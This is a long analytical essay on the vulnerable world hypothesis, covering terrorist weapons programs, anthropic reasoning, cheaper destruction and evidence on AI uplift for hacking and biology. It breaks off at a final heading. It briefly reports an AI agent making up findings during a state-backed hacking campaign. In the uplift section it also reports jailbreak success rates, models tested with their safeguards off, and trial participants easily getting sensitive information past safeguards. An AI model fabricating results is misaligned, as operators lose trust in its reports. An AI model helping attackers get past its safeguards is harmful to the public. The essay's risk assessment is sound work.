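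Bleek takes some comfort from how many obstacles stood between Aum and a successful biological attack. Danzig and colleagues are more worried by the cult's persistence, and compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. One former insider told them that Aum would have managed mass production within a few more years. Both readings are reasonable, since a later group might be more competent than Aum but might also face the police scrutiny that Aum escaped.

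### Al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda, like Aum, sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks both groups would probably have used them. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, and its recruits were working on anthrax in Afghanistan in 2001 when the American-led invasion ended the project. There is no good evidence that it ever had a usable nuclear or biological weapon. In September 2001, it killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. Al-Qaeda had money, patience and members who were willing to die, and its deadliest method required no scientific breakthrough. Competent groups may have avoided nuclear and biological weapons partly because ordinary weapons suited their purposes better.

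In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

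If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, material and laboratory that Aum had spent years trying to acquire. But he may not belong in the apocalyptic residual. Some of the letters told their readers to take penicillin, and investigators suspected he wanted to revive support for his work on anthrax vaccines. The case is better evidence that insiders sometimes misuse their access than that they want to cause mass death.

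One case is also very weak evidence of how often this happens. If, for illustration, 10,000 people had similar access over a 25-year period that included the attack, the rate would be one attack per 250,000 person-years, four times the one-in-a-million rate that Sotos assumed. But a single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 10 million person-years to one per 45,000.

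### Difficulty as protection

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts that after the subway attack, many experts expected other terrorists to copy Aum, while others expected them to keep to familiar weapons. Several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on that scale had taken place when *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited these forecasts, about 25 years after Aum was active. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of groups that wanted to destroy humanity has "vastly outweighed their capability", and that the chance of terrorists causing existential harm is extremely low in the near to medium term.

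Sceptics of the hypothesis can explain this record without relying on luck. Very few people want a global catastrophe, and the traits that make someone want one tend to make it harder for them to cause one. Someone who is suicidal or delusional will usually struggle to sustain years of careful technical work, and someone who hates all of humanity will find it hard to recruit colleagues. A group can supply the missing skills, but it has to keep its members loyal and its plans secret, which cuts it off from most of the experts it needs. The best-organized violent groups generally have political goals and want their supporters to survive, and governments can sometimes bargain with them.

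Very few people may therefore be both willing and able to attack. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could engineer an epidemic virus. If Bostrom's rate of one in a million applied to them, the expected number of willing attackers would be 0.09, and the chance of at least one would be about 9%. The chance is lower still if skilled people are less likely than others to want mass death.

The reply is that easier technology removes this protection. Danzig and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a terrorist needs days to make a conventional bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon, months for a biological one and years for a nuclear one. During those months or years, people can lose their nerve, quarrel or attract the police. If a weapon took one person an afternoon, the attacker would need no colleagues and little patience. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept much of this. They are reassured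 by the rarity of omnicidal groups only because a lone individual would find it much harder to do such damage, and they warn that advances in biotechnology are reducing the skill required. On Righetti's figures, AI coaching could raise the number of capable people to 981,000. At Bostrom's rate, the chance that at least one of them was willing would be about 63%.

So we cannot tell from past attempts how large the residual is. We can learn from them how many people would spend years on mass murder, but the number who would spend an afternoon on it could be far larger. Aum's inner circle of about a dozen was roughly one in 475 million of the world's people in 1995, while Bostrom's share would have been 5,700 people. Both figures could be correct. An airline pilot can already kill a great many people without help, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane, killing himself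 and the 149 others on board, though destroying a city would kill far more. The reply also holds only if technology becomes that easy to use, which we cannot learn from the motives of potential attackers.

### Does tyranny create people who want to destroy the world?

Bostrom mostly attributes the residual to human variety. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that who belongs to it can change, and that researchers should ask which experiences bring people into it. He argues that totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them, radicalizes "a significant fraction" of its members. In his account, some people embrace a regime's contempt for ordinary values, while others, often its victims, become so disillusioned that they come to hate humanity.

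He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and is later sent to a labor brigade. When she picks up a message from an alien civilization, she invites the aliens to invade Earth.

If Ćirković is right, surveillance meant to stop people from causing mass death could increase the number who would try. Stronger policing would push societies toward totalitarianism, which would radicalize more people and seem to justify still more policing. He recommends making societies less prone to totalitarianism and trying to deradicalize people who have already turned against humanity. Surveillance could still reduce attacks overall. If it doubled the number of would-be attackers but stopped nine in ten of them, successful attacks would fall by 80%. Under the logarithmic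 estimate of how many attackers a new weapon would require, changing the number of would-be attackers may also matter less than Ćirković hopes.

His evidence is thin. Apart from the novel, he cites general studies of totalitarianism and the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!", but he gives no data on the backgrounds of people who have planned mass killing. He himself mentions a counterexample from the novel, Ye's chief ally, an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not tyranny. Aum and the Columbine killers also came from democracies, although attacks and plots in closed societies are less likely to become public.

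Aum better supports his broader point that the residual can grow. Its members came for yoga and enlightenment, and the cult turned some of them into killers. When Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor, joined in 1988, a count of people who wanted mass death would not have included him. After he took part in murdering a lawyer and his family in 1989, he became distressed, and Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month while videos of his sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that he came out mentally stable and trusting Asahara. He went on to help with the sarin attacks, and said that he had felt no regret about the later violence.

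## Is there evidence that the hypothesis is true?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is hard to test because it is a claim about everything people might ever invent. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that even the invention of a cheap device that could wipe out humanity would not quite prove the hypothesis. The device would show that a catastrophe was possible, but not that it was nearly inevitable.

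The hypothesis is just as hard to refute. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that proving that no single technology destroys civilization would not be enough to refute it. Bostrom's exact definition refers to a set of capabilities, and inventions that are harmless one at a time may be dangerous together. How dangerous a technology is also depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already cope with it. The answer therefore depends on both the laws of physics and the offense-defense balance, meaning the resources needed to cause a harm compared with those needed to prevent or absorb it. The available evidence is indirect and can only make the hypothesis more or less plausible.

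### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Both hypotheses could be true. If some technology were almost certain to kill two billion people, but civilization would survive, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and could still be friendly by Nielsen's. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range of positions.

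He thinks much of the disagreement is about whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning cheap, simple instructions for making something catastrophic, which people would find once they understood enough science. He expected everyone to have an instinctive yes or no, but many people he met didn't want to discuss the question and in effect assumed a friendly world without arguing for it, as he had for most of his life. He suspects that people's answers depend on their training, since physicists, chemists and biologists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results, while an economist may not have. But he notes that many of the people most convinced that AI will cause disaster get their intuitions from science fiction.

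Expertise can mislead people too. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. He predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nothing in his experience suggested that bringing two small lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

The energy in a nuclear explosion is cheap. One kiloton is just over 4 trillion joules, or about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 110 American homes use in a year. Nielsen estimates that this much electricity would cost around $50,000 at a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real weapons can cost even less per kiloton. He cites an estimate of $4.9 million in 1996 dollars for an American B83 bomb, which yields up to 1.2 megatons. That is about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, though only a state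 with an established weapons industry could achieve it. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Almost all of a bomb's cost comes from the material, factories and expertise it requires. The low cost of the energy leaves open the possibility of a cheaper method, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which puts out ordinary fires, and sands made of magnesium grains thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. Then someone learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium ignites and burns so hot that it breaks down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the argument doesn't depend on the chemical details. Judging from their history,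 the inhabitants would have thought the planet was safe, and the danger would begin once they learned enough chemistry to start such a fire. We can't use the example to estimate how common such planets are, because Nielsen designed the planet to be flammable.

### Looking into the urn

We could look for dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. Ćirković complains that luck is "notoriously difficult" to prove in science, and that Bostrom treats invention as an essentially random process. He proposes that researchers map the "tech tree", the network of technologies that build on one another, including those that known physics allows but nobody can yet make. A car mechanic can know how groups of parts work together and which are likely to fail without knowing every part. Similarly, a map of the tech tree would reveal some of the black balls, which would be evidence about the hypothesis.

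Ćirković anticipates the objection that this map would be far too complex to draw. He answers with past predictions that proved too pessimistic, such as the philosopher Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. This answer is weak because many things people called impossible have stayed impossible. Small parts of the map do exist. In 2024, scientists warned against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, long before anyone could make it. But failing to find a black ball would prove little, as Leahy's confidence shows.

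Searching for a recipe for ruin could also be dangerous. Nielsen says he finds it very tempting to prove that one exists, but that scientists should resist. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. Another physicist read the interview and worked out a design. The main remaining obstacle was getting plutonium, which is hard to make and which governments control. A responsible person who found a recipe with no such obstacle would presumably keep quiet, so the lack of published recipes is less reassuring than it seems.

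### What does survival show?

Humanity has drawn a great many balls, and none was black. This is good evidence that the next ball is safe but much weaker evidence about a long series of them. Suppose that we began by considering every possible share of black balls in the urn equally likely. After n safe draws, the chance that the next m draws are all safe is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If we start by treating every proportion of black balls in the urn as equally likely, then after 1,000 safe draws the next one is 99.9% likely to be safe, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 is about 50%. If we had instead given even odds to the urn containing no black balls, and spread the rest of our belief evenly over the other proportions, that 50% would fall to about 0.05%. The record of safe draws therefore cannot settle how likely a black ball is, because the answer depends heavily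 on what we believed before looking at the record.

Both calculations also assume that future inventions resemble past ones. Nobody could have destroyed civilization with a plow or a loom, so thousands of years of using them safely are little evidence about engineered viruses, and the relevant record probably starts around 1945.

A different objection is that survival is no evidence at all, because people who failed to survive would not be here to notice. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate this with a supervolcano. Suppose that an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 such planets:

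- 500 have no eruption, and people survive on all of them.
- 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them.

Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the rate in their records. If eruptions were always fatal, no surviving planet would have one in its records, however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of how likely an event is if that event would certainly cause extinction.

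In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The records would look too safe to someone who already knew that the true chance was 50%. We don't know the true chance, and our survival is itself evidence that it is low. If a fatal eruption had a 50% chance in each period, humanity would have had about a 0.1% chance of lasting ten periods. At 1%, it would have had about a 90% chance. Lasting ten periods therefore favors the lower figure by about 900 to 1. When Thomas combines this effect with the one that Ćirković and colleagues describe, the two effects cancel out, and a long historical record is a reliable guide to the true chance.

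To show why the selection effect doesn't weaken the evidence, Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied Earth's history from a planet that is in no danger. She could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so she can treat the lack of fatal eruptions as ordinary evidence that they are rare. A person on Earth knows the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason for that person to reach a different conclusion. He compares the opposing view to a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She would catch no small fish whether or not the pond had any. The comparison fails because the size of the holes doesn't depend on what is in the pond, whereas humanity's long survival does depend on how often fatal eruptions happen. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute his treatment of what people should believe before they know who they are. His argument is still more convincing than the opposing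 view, because evidence doesn't become worthless just because we could not have observed the alternative.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid the problem by using the age of the Earth. If some cosmic process often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. They calculated that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years on average. This limit applies to natural events, so it provides little evidence about what people might build.

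The selection effect matters much less for Bostrom's hypothesis than for extinction, because his threshold for devastation leaves most people alive. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and killed 15% of the population. Across many such planets, 46% of the people alive afterwards would live on planets where it had happened. Estimating the chance from their history would understate it by a factor of less than 1.1, compared with 5.5 in the supervolcano example. If an invention had devastated civilization in the last 80 years, people would almost certainly have survived to record it.

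The Cold War is the main test of how much luck this took. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the chance that the Cuban missile crisis alone would lead to nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believed that the danger was always very low. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the selection argument to deny that the absence of a nuclear war shows that the risk was small. But a nuclear war would probably have left many survivors, so its absence is some evidence of low risk. The near misses, which historians can study directly, are evidence of higher risk.

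Life's long survival is good evidence that chance can't easily trigger a catastrophe, but poor evidence that people couldn't design one. In a novel by Kurt Vonnegut, for example, "ice-nine" is a form of ice that freezes any water it touches. One argument holds that if such a substance were easy to make, it would have formed by chance long ago and we would not exist. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements instead of searching at random.

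### Has destruction become cheaper?

A steady fall in the cost of destruction would be a reason to expect recipes for ruin even if nobody had yet found one. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that this trend exists. He notes that people often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but says he has "yet to see anyone show a data series" for any of these. He quotes Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers behind the supervolcano example, who plotted an index of weapon lethality that rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

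In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, written for The Technium in 2012 and later updated, the technology writer Kevin Kelly claims that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He asked weapons experts and looked through lists of mass killers, and found nobody who had killed more than several hundred people alone. Even the September 11 attacks killed about 150 people per hijacker. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three people per worker. In Kelly's view, more powerful weapons need more people, and the more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that some of them will resist it.

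Kelly's labor count for the atomic bomb is misleading, because most of that labor went into inventing the bomb and building the factories. Later bombs needed far fewer workers each, and the world had 70,000 warheads by 1986. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues against Kelly's view, saying that a single attacker or small group can now cause more destruction than ever. Both could be right, since Kelly mostly counts past killings and Schneier describes what attackers are capable of.

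A sudden jump could still follow a flat trend. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War had the force of several tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons. A plot of the power of bombs up to the spring of 1945 would have shown no sign of the jump. Hanson's point is a good reply to people who say the world is visibly becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, because the danger in his "easy nukes" scenario arrives without warning.

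The cost of causing destruction has also changed more in some fields than in others. Nuclear weapons are still hard to make. North Korea, the latest state to acquire them, needed a large national program and first tested one in 2006, more than 60 years after the first American test. In biology, some costs have fallen sharply. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by the late 2010s. The price of making DNA to order fell from roughly $10 per letter of genetic code around 2000 to about 10 cents by 2017.

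In 2017, the public learned that a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a virus that many scientists believed extinct, from DNA ordered from a company. The work reportedly cost about $100,000 and took about half a year. Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the 20th century and which only two laboratories in the world officially hold. The project therefore suggested that locking up the last samples of a virus may no longer keep it out of reach. But the team's leader had studied this family of viruses for decades, so the case is much weaker evidence of what beginners can do. Cheap DNA removes one obstacle to an attack, but an attacker still needs skill, so researchers now test whether AI systems can supply it.

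Hanson worries more generally that policy built around unlikely disasters could go wrong. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that judges who change the law to suit one extreme case may make it worse for all the others. Some extreme scenarios would justify more government and others less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He adds that policymakers responded badly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology. This is a good reason to be careful about remedies, but it has no bearing on whether a black ball exists.

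### A world that breaks by itself

Manheim thinks civilization could become vulnerable without drawing a black ball, because white and gray balls might accumulate until the whole system was fragile. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He presents this as a fifth kind of vulnerable world, alongside Bostrom's four.

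His basic model calculates the risk from many parts that might fail in the same way as the risk from many people who might attack. If a system needs all of its parts, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing, a system with three parts has about a 3% chance of failing and one with 100 parts has about a 63% chance. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbor if one of these failed. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialized computer chips, and software on distant servers that controls irrigation or tracks feed. A single failure could affect thousands of such farms at once.

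Companies often can't see these shared weaknesses. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down. Companies also spend less on safety than would be best for everyone, because a company can lose no more than it owns, even if its failure does much greater damage to others. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety could make matters worse. If failures became rarer but didn't stop, people would have time to build larger and more tightly connected systems before the next one.

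This would end in collapse only if people couldn't return to simpler technology, perhaps because they had scrapped the old machines and forgotten how to use them. Failures would also have to be rare enough for complexity to build up unnoticed, and they would have to spread from system to system or strike many at once. Manheim also assumes that new technology will keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical field, such as farming or communications, that society won't become rich enough to afford resilience easily, and that weaknesses will remain hard to find. He says the hypothesis fails if any of these last three assumptions is false. Computer networks are a partial counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail, though Manheim replies that such designs protect only against the faults engineers expect.

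In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most affected organizations recovered within days. Neither this shared failure nor any of Manheim's examples comes close to Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation, so they show that the mechanism is real but not that it can do damage on that scale.

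If Manheim is right, two of Bostrom's remedies, better policing and changing people's motives, would not prevent this kind of collapse, because nobody intends it. Manheim thinks global governance and limits on technology could still reduce the risk, but he puts more weight on research into technologies that make society more resilient. Such research would be worth doing even if his hypothesis is false, because a farm that can run without distant servers is also harder to disable on purpose.

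## How much does current AI help a lone attacker?

Righetti estimated that 981,000 people could engineer an epidemic virus, assuming that AI systems coached them. Researchers call such help uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. The evidence on uplift comes from tests, trials and real attacks, all of which can be misleading.

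- Test scores show what a model can do under set conditions. They exaggerate the danger if the test leaves out obstacles that a real attacker would meet, and understate it if a skilled user could have got more out of the model.
- Controlled trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they measure uplift directly. But the volunteers don't want to hurt anyone, the tasks are harmless substitutes, and the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear.
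- Records of attacks show what criminals and states have actually done. They miss attacks that nobody noticed, and they rarely reveal whether the attacker would have managed without AI.

### Hacking tests

Hacking happens on computers, so a test can let a model carry out the whole attack. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran such a test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from exploring a small, weakly defended company network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had finished.

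AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and, unlike earlier networks, contained no weak route for models to find. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Twelve runs are enough to show high reliability, since a model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

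| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, weakly defended | Hardened, no planted route |
| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Cost per success | $2,900–3,500 (rough outside estimate) | $168 (median) |

The April cost comes from a blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), which judged a human expert cheaper, at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work. With AISI's figure of 20 hours, the expert would have cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. By December the model was much cheaper than the expert, since $168 pays for about one hour of an expert's time at Bowley's rates.

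The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.
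- A setup error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Unlike most real networks, Zero Energy also had no staff to make mistakes and no forgotten old equipment, which probably made it harder to attack. AISI adds that a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but this matters less than usual because the models did everything themselves once they were given a goal, and a beginner with the same unrestricted access could presumably have given them that goal.

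Other tests gave more mixed results. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the questions have become too easy or too familiar.

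The public gets these models with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer is far short of a completed attack, which may take hundreds of steps. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

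### Recorded attacks

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and then extort them. This is the clearest early example of one person doing what would normally take a team. In November 2025 the company described a larger campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, and the group broke into a few of them. The agent also made up some of its findings, so the operators could not rely on its output without checking it.

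For most of 2026, models could do more in tests than officials saw attackers do with them in practice. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or with resold access to commercial models. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency judged these tools to be faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers without them. But the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their activity was easy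 to detect, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of it. Part of the rise may also come from established criminals switching to AI tools, which would add AI-assisted attacks without adding attackers.

One of the victims was the European Commission, which detected an attack on October 22. Attackers reportedly used Artex, a free AI hacking platform, and disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission found no evidence of a broad leak of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) describes the attacker as "an unknown individual or group". If it was one person with a free tool, AI may have helped them a great deal, but the harm was still mostly administrative.

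There are also a few cases of physical violence. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. He had written that it would be better if nobody were born, a view close to that of the negative utilitarians whom Kallenborn and Ackerman worried about. Investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Nobody knows how much the answers added to what he could have found elsewhere. Prosecutors alleged that an accomplice had sent him a large quantity of chemicals for making explosives, which a chat program could not have done.

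### Biology on a screen and in the laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices using AI models from mid-2025 and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI gave answers that were 4.16 times as accurate as those from novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

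Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. That comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The study was also small. Ten people answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and the other 47 did programming tasks. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so more skilled users could have got more from them. About 90% of participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

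*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant experience, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters off. The main test was whether participants could complete three tasks that model part of the process of making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease.

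Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. The confidence interval runs from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people with AI to succeed and 12% of those without.

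AI may have helped with the smaller steps. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

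The two studies used models of the same generation, so model quality can't explain the difference between their results. The more likely reason is that a novice can copy a good answer from a screen, but has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand and notice when it is going wrong. Current models are much stronger, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently. Results would probably change most in the DNA task, where the models made many of the mistakes. It is harder to guess whether better advice would help novices as much with the hands-on work.

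Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, had expected AI coaching to increase the number of capable people elevenfold. A gain of 1.4 times per task could come close to that if gains multiplied across tasks, since seven tasks in a row would then become about 10.5 times as likely to all succeed. The trial offers little support for such compounding. Three tasks at 1.4 each would give a gain of 2.7, but Hong and colleagues put the gain for completing the three main tasks at only 1.3. People good enough to finish one task may tend to finish the next with or without AI.

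### Risk ratings and expert forecasts

AI developers rate their own models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". For GPT-6 Astra, it at first said only that it could not rule out "Critical". It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch in November 2026, and AISI said its December results supported that rating for both Astra models.

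In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues note that one reason was a set of small trials in which the model helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution and treated an agent as "High" in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. These ratings reflect how careful developers chose to be under uncertainty, so they are compatible with the weak laboratory results.

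Experts consider serious harm quite likely, but at a much lower threshold than Bostrom's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, those who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave a 21% chance that these would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. But "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the attackers could be states. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, still below Bostrom's 1.2 billion, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. All these judgments predate the hacking results of 2026.

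### From intent to mass harm

An attacker has to plan, acquire what the plan requires, produce a weapon and deliver it. AI affects these steps very unevenly.

| Step | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | AI helps a great deal | AI can do it |
| Acquisition | Mostly physical: materials, equipment, somewhere to work | Cheap and digital |
| Production | Physical, with a small and uncertain benefit from AI advice | AI can do it |
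| Delivery | Physical, though a contagious disease then spreads by itself | Digital, but mass death requires damage to physical systems |

The laboratory trial did not test whether participants could acquire equipment and supplies, because Hong and colleagues provided them. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and they warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone. Aum Shinrikyo's biological program failed even though the group had money, buildings and a trained virologist.

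If an attack needs every step to succeed, even perfect help with one step leaves the attacker likely to fail if the others are hard. Suppose, for illustration, that a beginner has a 25% chance of producing a sound plan, a 10% chance of then acquiring what it requires, a 5% chance of making the weapon and a 20% chance of delivering it. The chance of succeeding at all four is 1 in 4,000. Perfect planning advice would raise it to 1 in 1,000. If production also became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise to about 1 in 700.

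This calculation leaves out people who would never have started without AI. A project that looks hopeless at the start deters almost everyone, and in the laboratory trial people with AI were more likely to begin each task. AI might therefore increase the number of attempts even where it barely improves each attempt's chance of success. AI is less likely to change what people want. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals fundamentally.

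### Does this amount to a Type-1 vulnerability?

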